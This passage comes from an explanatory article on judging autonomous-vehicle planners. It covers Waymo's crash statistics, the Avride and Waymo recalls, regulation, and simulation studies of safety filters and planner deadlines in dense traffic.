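| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The rates in Waymo's analysis are about two and a half times as high for both Waymo and the human drivers, yet the reductions are nearly identical. Some of that agreement is probably luck, because the periods and methods differ. The agreement still makes it unlikely that Waymo's choice of benchmark created the whole effect.

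The reduction in injuries is partly due to empty cars. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 had nobody inside. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a driverless car "safe". In other research, Waymo compares its system with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. We therefore can't tell from the road record whether the cars meet the competent-driver standard.

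### What the record reveals about the planner

A crash rate measures the whole service, including the sensors, the brakes, the staff who advise cars remotely, and the company's decisions about where to drive. Neither analysis separates the planner from the rest, let alone its learned parts from its rules.

Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the human benchmark. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with a predicted 169, and these crashes make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

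In the earlier data, Teoh and colleagues separated front-to-rear crashes by which vehicle struck the other. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 13 times, a rate 40% below the human one, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. A planner that keeps its distance would produce the first result. The second slightly eases the concern that planners brake hard without regard for the vehicle behind, a fault that nuPlan's scoring rule would miss.

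Neither analysis gives a crash rate for dense traffic. The nearest substitute is San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. But their human crash rate for San Francisco also covers the surrounding urban area, and Waymo's cars may have driven more in the city's busiest parts. If so, 35% understates the improvement.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. This makes the comparison fairer, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. But Waymo's total can then omit crashes that a planner causes in crowded traffic. For example, if a robotaxi squeezed into a merge and the driver behind swerved into a third car, the total would not include that crash.

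### Lane changes into other cars

Physical driving can expose failures to avoid collisions, as it did with Avride, a smaller robotaxi developer. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin involving Avride's system, which an estimated 200 vehicles used. Investigators watched video of every crash and saw cars change lanes into vehicles beside them, fail to slow for vehicles ahead, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury. NHTSA wrote that the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

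Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride states that the system could veer or merge toward a vehicle in the next lane without yielding or leaving enough room. It describes the cause only as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence" in certain scenarios. Avride mentions 21 incidents in the report instead of 16 crashes and doesn't explain the difference.

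A lane change into another car can begin with a missed detection, a bad forecast or a planner that accepts too small a gap. Avride's remedy suggests that planning was at fault in at least some cases. It restricts sideways maneuvers and blocks a lane change when the system identifies a potential conflict, which helps only if the system has detected the other vehicle. Avride doesn't specify how much of its planner is learned, so the case is evidence about planning in general more than about neural networks.

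An operator sat in the driver's seat during all 16 crashes. Avride reported that the car could start these maneuvers too suddenly for the operator to take over in time. A human supervisor is therefore a weaker safeguard against a sudden swerve than against a slow drift out of the lane.

Avride released the main fixes between January and March and finished installing them on April 27, more than a week before NHTSA opened its investigation. But it didn't begin its full review of crashes, near misses and occasions when the automation disengaged until late June, when NHTSA asked for more information. Its safety team identified the lane-change fault on August 13, and the company decided the same day to report it. The recall report gives no mileage and no crash rate before or after the fixes, so an outsider cannot calculate how dangerous the cars were or how much they improved.

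In a related case, the robotaxi company Zoox recalled the software on 332 vehicles that sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*.

### How to show that a fix works

Waymo had an explanation for its school-bus fault and a specific remedy, but the incidents continued. Its engineers identified the fault in October 2025, the month NHTSA opened its first investigation. On October 30, a company committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it on every affected car between November 5 and 17, after what its recall report calls "successful validation" without describing it.

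A year later, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall has solved the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the totals are confidential.

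We can't conclude much from "most" without knowing how long the two periods were. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix was complete and 15 in the next 20 weeks of school. Then 60% came afterward, but the weekly rate fell by 40%, and the rate per car would have fallen further if the fleet was growing. Still, if the fix had removed the only cause, the incidents should have stopped, so 15 more would mean the fix was incomplete or there was another cause.

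At least one incident had another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The fix in Waymo's recall report concerned how the car's own software handles blocking traffic, so the fix may have worked as intended here. The investigation is still open.

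To show that a fix works, a developer should first sort the incidents by cause and rerun the recorded encounters with the old and new software. Then it needs to measure failures per encounter on the road rather than per mile, since a car can drive for days without meeting a stopped school bus. By the rule of three, it would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

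Waymo's main public evidence is that it has had no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny reports. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to notice the violation and act on it, and schools close for the summer. Local officials had also asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were traveling to and from school, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would comply. Driving less at those hours would reduce citations even if the software hadn't improved.

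### Track tests

A developer can test the real car on a closed track without putting the public at risk. Testers move foam cars and dummies into its path on low motorized platforms, so the car hits foam if it fails to stop. They can also repeat a cut-in many times with almost the same gap and speed.

Track tests are a poor way to estimate how often a planner fails, because each run takes time to set up. Twenty runs of the same cut-in without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 14%. Track tests are better for measuring quantities that other methods have to assume. The RSS example assumed that the following car responds within 0.5 seconds. If a track test of the complete car measures a response time of 0.7 seconds, the safe distance at 15 m/s rises from 27.8 m to 33.7 m, and a checker that still uses 0.5 seconds no longer guarantees a safe distance.

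Crowded traffic is harder to stage on a test track. Testers can choreograph a few vehicles, but professional drivers following a script don't hesitate, misjudge gaps or get impatient the way commuters do. A track test can show that the car brakes in time when one vehicle cuts in, but not how twenty ordinary drivers will respond when the car tries to merge.

### Putting the evidence together in a safety case

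A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo describes its own as a formal explanation of how it decides that its cars are ready for public roads, including its methods, metrics and test results. Waymo treats crash statistics as a later check on that decision.

Suppose a developer claims that its car will not run into the vehicle ahead in a dense merge. A proof can show that the following-distance rule prevents such a collision if the car brakes and responds as assumed. Track tests have to confirm the braking and response time, and recorded scenes have to show how reliably the car detects vehicles that cut in. Simulation can test whether the planner and the checker work together, if the developer has shown that the simulator is accurate enough. Once the car is on the road, the developer has to monitor whether other drivers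 brake harder than the rule allows for.

Writing down the safety argument makes its gaps easier to find. If nobody has measured braking on wet roads, the proof doesn't establish that the car is safe in the rain, however good the simulation scores are. But the company that writes the safety case also wants to launch the car, and an outside reviewer may not know which scenarios the company missed. The release that triggered the school-bus fault presumably passed Waymo's approval process. A good safety case should therefore specify in advance which road events would prove it wrong and who then has the authority to stop the cars.

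### What the law requires

US federal law doesn't require a developer to prove before launch that a driverless system avoids collisions. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and none of those standards tests how a driverless system behaves in traffic. Most federal evidence comes after launch, when companies must report certain crashes and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. Teoh and colleagues note that they could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no national rule requires companies to report how many miles they drive. In June 2025, NHTSA also raised the damage threshold for reports, so the data now include fewer trivial scrapes, but also fewer minor crashes that could reveal a problem early.

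NHTSA plans to add performance requirements. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the agency would ask the public and industry to help identify "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure them. The agency hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants standards objective enough that a manufacturer can be certain whether its vehicle complies. Such tests would set a useful minimum, but developers could tune a planner to pass a short, fixed list, so regulators would need to vary the gaps and speeds in the tests.

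The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 requires much more before launch, including a safety case and physical tests. The regulation's standard is a competent human driver, which an approval authority has to turn into something measurable.

An older UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, shows how that can be done. When a slower car cuts in, the system has to avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

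v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² and the second for the delay before braking takes effect. With a closing speed of 6 m/s, the limit is 0.85 seconds, or a gap of 5.1 m. In the dense-merge example used throughout, both cars are moving at the same speed when the cut-in happens, and the danger comes from the braking that follows. This formula doesn't cover that, so a regulator would need a separate test for it.

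In the EU, a fully automated driving system needs approval under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The manufacturer must document its safety concept and how it manages safety. Authorities examine this material and test the vehicle on tracks and public roads. Once its vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must keep reporting on safety. The manufacturer can use simulation as evidence only if it shows that the simulation is credible.

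In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. In 2025, the government said it planned to have the full authorization system working in the second half of 2027.

### Harm before evidence, and averages

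Critics object that road evidence arrives only after the public has faced the risk. Driving 136 million miles to find out whether a car kills people more often than human drivers do would be indefensible if the answer turned out to be yes. Developers respond by increasing exposure in stages, from simulation and tracks to supervised driving and then a small driverless fleet. At each stage they look for near misses and hard braking so they don't have to wait for injuries.

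This answer works only if someone acts on the early signs. Avride had the near-miss records and the supervisors, but its cars still had 16 crashes. Restricting where the cars drive can work faster than a software fix. When Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026). It also restricted freeway driving after some cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, according to NHTSA.

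Averages also hide rare situations. Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus fault, so those incidents don't affect the 82% reduction in injury crashes. A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly do something that parents would find intolerable. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on January 12, but human behavior isn't a good excuse, since most people would want a robotaxi to do better.

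A fleet's crash rate cannot show whether the planner drove well in a particular crash. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) noted that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A competent driver might have slowed down before the child was visible. To judge whether the planner should have done so, investigators need the car's speed and a reconstruction of the scene.

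More miles allow finer comparisons. In 50 million miles, Teoh and colleagues found only three police-reportable crashes between Waymo cars and cyclists, which was consistent with anything from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo counted nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from its human benchmark. No one has made a comparison like this for crowded merges. It would require companies to report how many merges their cars attempted and how many led to a collision, including collisions between other vehicles that had to make room.

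## Whether guarantees hold in crowded traffic

The debate over guarantees in dense traffic rests mostly on mathematics and simulation, because collision rates for crowded merges on real roads are not available. Some researchers hold that a worst-case guarantee keeps a car from making progress in dense traffic, since stopping is often the only plan it allows. Others think most of this caution comes from crude methods. For example, a safety filter that treats cars as disks and assumes that any driver might brake or swerve at any moment will block many harmless maneuvers. These researchers argue that better geometry and prediction would allow those maneuvers without giving up the guarantee.

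### What crowding changes

A scene with n vehicles contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could collide, so 5 vehicles make 10 pairs and 50 make 1,225. The ego vehicle belongs to only n − 1 of these pairs, but the others matter because a car that brakes or swerves to avoid one neighbor can move into the path of another.

The areas that other vehicles might occupy also merge. Suppose the ego vehicle wants to move into a 20 m gap between two cars in the next lane. All three vehicles are driving at 10 m/s, and either car could brake or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After t seconds, the front car could be up to 1.5t² meters behind its constant-speed position, and the rear car up to 1.5t² meters ahead of its own. The space guaranteed to stay free is therefore 20 − 3t² meters, which falls to 8 m after two seconds and to zero after about 2.6 seconds. To guarantee room for a 4.6 m car after four seconds, the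 gap would have to start at about 53 m, and few drivers leave that much space at that speed.

The calculation overstates some of this lost space because it treats the two cars separately. The gap closes completely only if the rear car accelerates while the car ahead brakes. Pek and Althoff's fallback method also needs less space, because the automated car must always have an escape but need not be guaranteed to complete the lane change. However, the natural escape is back into the original lane, and in crowded traffic another car may have moved up into that space.

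Experiments with small robots show that success rates can fall quickly as robots are added. In *Training-Free Diffusion Planning with Analytical Local Scores* (2026), simulated robots had to pass through an opening wide enough for only one. A standard planner, which samples many random action sequences, succeeded in 96% of trials with two robots, 51% with six and 20% with eight. The paper's own planner succeeded in 69% of trials with eight robots but only 31% with twelve. *SMART* (2025) attributes similar failures to a lack of overall coordination between planners that each solve their own part of the problem. Their robots can deadlock or keep moving without making progress.

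A planner can also perform well until the crowd reaches a certain density. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a simulated factory robot that kept about 1 m from everyone and hit nobody among 10 pedestrians. With more than about 20, it could no longer find a route that stayed 1.2 m from people, and collisions began. With 50, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run. Neither experiment involved cars, but both suggest that results at one density don't reliably predict results at a higher one.

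### The freezing robot problem

A planner that refuses to take risks in a crowd may stop moving altogether, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that cannot make any progress toward its goal. Typically, the planner forecasts where each pedestrian might go, and the forecasts together cover every route. The robot waits, then waits again in the next cycle because the crowd looks much the same.

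There may be space even when the robot predicts none, because people usually make room for something that moves toward them. Fan, Cheng and their coauthors therefore used reinforcement learning to train a policy that accounts for this cooperation. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) instead predict where the robot would get stuck and steer it around that zone in advance. They report more than 80% less freezing in difficult scenes.

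In a driving test, freezing appears as a route timeout. Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025), in *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, simulated a truck that had 15 seconds to change lanes in slow traffic, next to another truck whose driver might or might not let it in. A robust planner, which allows for everything the other driver might do, ran out of time in 31% of 100 runs. The best chance-constrained planners, which may ignore sufficiently unlikely outcomes, ran out of time in 22% or 23%. No planner caused a collision. With 100 runs each, a difference of eight or nine points could be due to chance. The published outcomes for two of the seven planners also add up to more than 100%.

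In a simulation of two trucks approaching an unregulated crossing, the robust planner never went first in 10,000 runs. A planner with a 5% risk limit at each time step went first in 50% of runs and came within the 0.6 m safety margin in 4.9%. The planners followed one precomputed strategy instead of replanning, so a real system might do better. Still, coming too close at about 5% of crossings would be unacceptable on a road.

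Even that limit holds only if the planner has the true probability of each human decision. Börve and colleagues acknowledge that the planner loses its probabilistic guarantee when it learns these probabilities from data, as it did in the lane-change test.

### When no permitted action is left

In dense traffic, some filters fail in a more dangerous way than freezing the car in place. They start braking too late, and then no action within the car's limits satisfies their own safety condition. Engineers call this infeasibility.

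A safety filter can intervene too late to prevent a crash. In one example, the ego vehicle merges at 10 m/s behind a stopped car and can brake at up to 6 m/s². Its filter uses a one-step barrier condition, which lets the gap shrink by at most 20% in each 0.1-second step. The ego vehicle covers 1 m per step, so the filter does nothing while the gap is more than 5 m. Once the gap is 4 m, the condition lets it shrink by only 0.8 m. The ego vehicle would then have to slow from 10 to 8 m/s in one step, which requires braking at 20 m/s², well beyond its limit. The crash had already become unavoidable when the gap fell below 8.3 m, the ego vehicle's stopping distance.

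The barrier function described earlier, based on the distance left after an emergency stop, avoids this problem for a single stationary obstacle. In a roundabout, the filter needs an equivalent function for many moving cars that turn, stay in narrow lanes and approach from several directions at once.

### Predicting every vehicle to a standstill

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, November 2026) proposes such a filter, the Backup-Horizon control barrier function. It is designed for traffic in which every vehicle is automated and a trained network proposes each vehicle's actions.

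Every 0.1 seconds, the filter predicts what would happen if the vehicles carried out the proposed actions for one step and then all braked as hard as possible to a standstill, steering along their routes. For each step of this prediction, it calculates the clearance between every pair of vehicles, treating them as rectangles, and between each vehicle and the edges of its lane. It subtracts a required minimum of 10 cm between vehicles and 2 cm at the lane edges. For each pair and each lane edge, the smallest result over the whole prediction is the backup value B. The filter accepts the proposed actions only if every backup value satisfies

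B(next step) ≥ (1 − λ) × B(now)

where λ is the largest fraction by which B may shrink in one step. Otherwise, it looks for the closest actions that do satisfy the condition.

In the merge example, B is roughly the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. With the same 20% limit, the filter starts braking when B falls below 5 m. When B is 4 m, the actual gap is still about 12 m, and gentle braking of about 1.2 m/s² is enough.

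If no backup value B is negative, an immediate emergency stop by all the vehicles satisfies the condition, because B is the smallest margin during that stop. The filter therefore always has a permitted action, a property called recursive feasibility. The joint stop also satisfies the conditions for all pairs and lane edges at once, so avoiding one vehicle never makes it impossible to avoid another.

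### Dividing the margin between two vehicles

A central computer could choose every vehicle's action together, but the computation grows with the number of vehicles. Xu and colleagues therefore let each vehicle choose its own action after a single broadcast of all vehicles' positions, motion and routes. However, two vehicles may each make a change that is safe by itself but unsafe when combined with the other's.

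They solve this by dividing the permitted loss of clearance between the cars in advance. Suppose λ is 50% and two cars' predicted stops bring them within 2.1 m of each other, so B is 2 m. B may fall to 1 m, so the two cars can use up a total of 1 m at that point in the prediction. If one car is 10 m behind the other, the formula gives about three-quarters of this to the rear car, which is more likely to need it, and the rest to the car in front.

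An older method allows each car half of the total permitted loss in safety margin, and measures each car's movement against where the other would be if it braked. If both cars turn during the same time step instead of moving as predicted, their combined loss can exceed the limit. Xu and colleagues measure both cars' movements along the same fixed line, which keeps the combined loss within the limit. However, the filter also rejects some safe combinations in which one car would use more than its share and the other less.

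### How the alternatives failed

Xu and colleagues tested the filter in simulations of a roundabout with 16 vehicles and an intersection with 12, both modeled on real ones in Aachen, Germany. They used ten partly trained policies that drove fast and crashed often, and ran each policy on both maps, including the one it had not trained on. They tested each filter in 60 one-minute runs.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the assured stop (of 60) | Emergency fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle-steps |
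|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – |
| Five one-step filters | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 each | – |
| Braking prediction with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 | 3.3 |
| Backup-Horizon, margin split in half | 0 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 |
| Backup-Horizon, centralized | 0 | 0 | 7.4 |
| Backup-Horizon, simplified vehicle shapes | 0 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Backup-Horizon, complete method | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

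Every collision that occurred under a one-step filter came after a step in which no action met the filter's conditions. These filters had to relax their conditions in 18% to 59% of steps. With most of them, cars hit the lane boundaries, but with one that computed exact distances between shapes, most collisions were between vehicles.

The fixed-horizon and half-split versions had no collisions, but in some runs the cars reached states from which the predicted emergency stop was no longer safe, so they lost the guarantee of avoiding a crash. Model predictive shielding kept its guarantee by replacing every unacceptable action with emergency braking, and it did this 20 times as often as the complete method. The centralized version was just as safe but braked both cars whenever a pair failed its final check. It also took 81 milliseconds per step instead of 13.

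These results only partly support the claim that better geometry removes excess caution. Looking ahead to a standstill prevented the collisions. A one-step filter with exact vehicle shapes still had 0.61 collisions per kilometer, while the Backup-Horizon filter with simplified shapes had none. Exact shapes halved the number of emergency fallbacks but left the number of vehicles reaching their exits unchanged at 1.2 per second. Better geometry may matter more in narrower streets.

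The simulator moved the cars with the same equations that the proof assumes. The absence of collisions is therefore good evidence that the software does what the proof requires, but not that real cars would behave like the simulated ones.

### More vehicles, but not many more neighbors

In May 2026, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) warned in *Beyond Safety Filtering* that filtering actions during driving is hard to scale when many vehicles' constraints affect one another. They instead used a barrier condition as a reward during training. The later filter largely solves this scaling problem in simulation. As the number of vehicles on the roundabout rose from 2 to 50, the filter's average computing time per step rose only from 3.3 to 8 milliseconds. The centralized version exceeded the 100 milliseconds available once there were 20 vehicles.

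The number of pairs of cars grows quickly as traffic increases, but each car has to consider only the cars it could reach before both had stopped. Cars drive more slowly in dense traffic, so they travel less far before stopping. With 30 to 50 vehicles on the roundabout, even the car with the most neighbors to consider had only 9 to 12. Letting each car decide for itself reduced the average speed by at most 5%.

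### Training with the filter

A filter that corrects a bad policy can also help improve it. Xu and colleagues continued training the crash-prone policies with the filter on and a penalty for every correction. None of the 20 training runs had a collision. In separate tests with the filter off, the training reduced the policies' collision rate from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometer. The number of vehicles reaching their exits rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second, so the policies didn't reduce collisions by stopping.

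Training without a filter and with a conventional reward reduced the rate only to 0.59 collisions per kilometer. Training with model predictive shielding as the filter also reduced it to 0.04, so the improvement doesn't depend on this particular filter. But 0.04 collisions per kilometer is still one every 25 km, so the trained policy would need the filter on the road. The filter changed 6% of the policy's actions, compared with 14% before the extra training.

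Training alone transfers poorly to new roads. Xu and colleagues trained another set of policies from the start with a reward based on the Backup-Horizon condition. These policies had 0.05 collisions per kilometer on a familiar map but 0.59 on an unfamiliar one.

### Faster than human drivers, among cooperative cars

The strongest evidence that a vehicle can still make progress in traffic under a guarantee comes from a comparison with 1,264 human-driven cars and vans recorded at the same roundabout. Xu and colleagues replaced each with a simulated vehicle that entered at the same time and followed the same route. Over 115 km, the simulated vehicles had no collisions and reduced the median travel time from 12 to 10.3 seconds. Only 2% stopped before entering, compared with 13.8% of the human drivers.

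The automated cars saved most of this time by accepting smaller gaps. A human driver was about equally likely to enter or wait when a car already on the roundabout was 3.9 seconds from the merge point. For the automated cars, this time was 1.4 seconds. One car entered so close in front of another that the second had to slow from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. The filter allowed this because it has no right-of-way rules and relied on the other car to cooperate. The ride was also rougher, with about four times as much jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

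As a measurement alone, 115 km without a collision is weak evidence. By the rule of three, it is consistent with a collision every 38 km. The case for the filter's safety therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions, which are demanding:

- Every vehicle moves exactly as the model predicts, and the guarantee covers only the moments at which the filter runs.
- The vehicles start in a state from which they can all stop safely, and any vehicle that arrives later preserves this.
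- All vehicles cooperate and share their states, routes and physical limits over a reliable connection with no delay.

At 10 m/s, a car moves 1 m between two runs of the filter, which is ten times the required clearance between vehicles. If a message arrives 0.1 seconds late, the other car's reported position could also be off by 1 m.

Cooperation is the hardest assumption to meet on a public road. Suppose the ego vehicle's emergency stop would end with its front in a junction, while a crossing car would stop 3 m short of it. If a person is driving the crossing car and doesn't brake, the ego vehicle will have stopped in its path. The comparison also excluded periods with pedestrians or cyclists. Xu and colleagues list mixed traffic and vulnerable road users as future work, so their result applies to a roundabout full of connected automated cars and doesn't show what happens when one such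 car joins human-driven traffic.

### Sampling for a way out

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) presents a filter that checks each action the planner proposes. The filter predicts the next state, then tries 757 possible sequences of later actions. If at least one sequence stays safe, the filter allows the proposed action and stores the safest sequence as a fallback. If none does, it executes the fallback from the previous cycle.

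They tested the filter with a learned policy at a simulated intersection without traffic lights, running 100 new cases for each number of vehicles. Without the filter, 4 cases ended in a collision with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. With the filter, none did. It intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases respectively. If those included every case that would otherwise have ended in a collision, the filter also intervened in 4, 9 and 23 cases that would have ended without one. Some of those may have been near misses, but unnecessary interventions appear to increase quickly even between three and five vehicles.

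The guarantee in the paper's title limits this excess caution in a narrow sense. Whenever the filter intervenes, at most 10% of the sequences it could have drawn would have been safe, barring an extremely small chance that the samples mislead. The sample size comes from the formula that Smith and colleagues used to certify a drone's states. But if the filter searches in the wrong places, it can miss an easy escape maneuver and still meet the 10% limit. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is not an absolute measure of how restrictive the filter is.

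In their test with a single robot among obstacles, the robot got stuck when the samples clustered around one direction, but it reached its goal when they spread out to cover several routes. Some freezing may therefore happen because a poor search misses a safe route that exists.

In the intersection test, the vehicles could change only their speed along fixed paths, and the software had full information about how all of them would move. Like the Backup-Horizon results, the test is evidence about coordinated automated traffic.

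A filter can also become stricter as traffic gets denser. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tested such a filter on four simulated driving tasks, where it reduced the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. The guarantee limits a measure of risk based on distance to other vehicles, and it holds only if every state has an acceptable fallback action, a condition most likely to fail in dense traffic.

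### Learning how other drivers behave

An autonomous car can observe how nearby people drive, even without knowing their routes. If a nearby car has been moving steadily, the planner might allow for only small changes in its speed instead of the hardest possible braking. If that car speeds up or brakes by at most 0.2 m/s², after four seconds it will be within 1.6 m of where it would have been at constant speed. With a limit of 3 m/s², it could be up to 24 m away.

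*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that starts with a narrow range of accelerations for each neighboring car. When the planner observes an acceleration outside that range, it widens the range, which enlarges the area that the car might reach. The planner computes two trajectories that share their first few steps. The nominal trajectory assumes that other cars keep their current velocity, and the contingency trajectory stays outside every area they might reach. The ego vehicle can therefore make progress without committing to a path that has no safe alternative.

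The planner was tested in a highway scene in which a car changes lanes, pauses and then suddenly cuts in front of the ego vehicle. Each planner ran 33 times, with varied timing.

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Average speed | Smallest distance to another vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-velocity forecast only | 27% | 19.86 m/s | 0.31 m |
| Worst-case areas | 0% | 15.75 m/s | 6.53 m |
| Learned areas | 0% | 19.31 m/s | 1.48 m |

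The planner with learned areas avoided collisions while driving almost as fast as the one that relied on the forecast, which suggests that better prediction can remove much of the excess caution. But 33 runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of 9%, and all of them were versions of one cut-in. Much of the speed advantage also depended on good sensing. When measurement noise was ten times the normal level, the average speed fell to 15.9 m/s, close to the worst-case planner's.

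The guarantee is also weaker than a worst-case one. Yang and colleagues prove that a safe trajectory remains available as long as each neighbor stays within its learned range for the whole planning horizon, about four seconds in their tests. The guarantee may lapse when a driver first does something new. If a previously steady driver brakes at 5 m/s², after one second the car is 2.5 m behind where it would have been at constant speed, whereas the initial range allowed for only 0.1 m. The software widens the range as soon as it detects the change, but by then there may be no safe trajectory left.

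The right width for the starting range depends on how often drivers who seem calm suddenly brake or swerve, which only data from real traffic can establish. Yang and colleagues also ran physical tests, but with just two one-tenth-scale cars and without any crowding.

### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

The best results so far come from tests in which every car cooperates or only one driver misbehaves. These tests can't show whether a guarantee remains useful among many human drivers. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) identifies a similar gap in research on robots in crowds, where many demonstrations don't report controlled densities or test robots at densities beyond those used in development.

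A better experiment would have people in linked driving simulators share a merge with automated cars. Researchers would raise the density in steps, from free-flowing traffic to a near standstill, and vary the proportion of human drivers. They would test the same learned planner with each of three filters: a worst-case filter, a filter with learned limits, and a version of the Backup-Horizon filter adapted to drivers who don't communicate. Runs with only human drivers would show how many merges are possible at each density.

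The researchers would need to report collisions (including those between other vehicles), interventions and completed merges together for each traffic density. They should also count the steps in which a filter had no permitted action or a driver went outside the predicted limits, and the times human drivers had to get out of an automated car's way.

If the worst-case filter stalls at densities where people still merge, and the learned filter keeps merging there without more collisions or lapses in its guarantee, then better prediction removes most of the excess caution. If those lapses become common as traffic gets denser, the learned filter makes its extra progress by taking risks that the guarantee doesn't cover. The experiment would have to be large because the rule of three applies separately at each density.

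## What happens when a plan arrives late or not at all

Researchers disagree about how serious it is when a planner in dense traffic fails to finish a plan in time. Some treat lateness as a performance problem. If no new plan arrives, the car follows a fallback trajectory, slows down and tries again. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), which presents a planner for streets with blind spots, takes this approach. Others treat regular lateness as a safety failure. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* that developers should reject a model that can't meet the controller's deadline, however well it scores on driving benchmarks.

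A car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) travels 1.5 m during a delay of 0.1 seconds, 7.5 m during 0.5 seconds and 22.5 m during 1.5 seconds. The safe following distance grows faster than this, because RSS allows for the car speeding up before it responds. With the RSS settings used earlier, a car that responds within 0.5 seconds needs a gap of 27.8 m. Adding each delay to that response time raises the gap to 30.8 m, 42.9 m and 77 m respectively. In dense traffic, other drivers would move into a 77 m gap almost immediately.

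### Late, unsolved or crashed

One reason a controller can be left without a new plan is that the plan is late. A late plan is complete, but it describes the scene as the sensors captured it some time ago.

Some planners take longer in some scenes than in others. *CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that proposes a short motion and a second network that checks whether it would lead to a collision over the next few seconds. The planner keeps proposing motions until one passes or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. Such a planner will probably take longest in dangerous scenes, where a delay is most harmful, and it may run out of attempts before any motion passes.

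A solver can also finish on time without finding a plan. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares two ways of ranking traffic rules on 1,750 CommonRoad scenarios. The method that had to satisfy its constraints exactly found no feasible plan in 51.3% of them. Sometimes no safe plan exists, but a solver can also miss a safe plan that does exist, as happened 14 times in Pek and Althoff's recorded drives.

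If the planning process crashes, it sends neither a plan nor an error message. Any fallback software on the same computer may stop working too.

The controller cannot at first distinguish between a late plan, a failed solver and a crash of the planning software, but each calls for a different response. A late plan may still be usable when it arrives, and a failed solver may have a partial solution. If the software crashes, the car can use only what it stored beforehand.

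### What deadlines did to planners in simulation

Huang and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested several public driving models on Bench2Drive routes. The simulator normally waits for each plan, but they set a deadline and repeated the last steering, throttle and brake command whenever a plan missed it. They used five routes in each of three towns, with two or three random seeds.

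SimLingo, a planner built on a language model, typically takes about 0.6 seconds per plan. Without a deadline, it collided on 0%, 7% and 27% of routes in the three towns. With a 0.5-second deadline, it collided on 80%, 80% and 90% of routes and covered only about half of the total distance.

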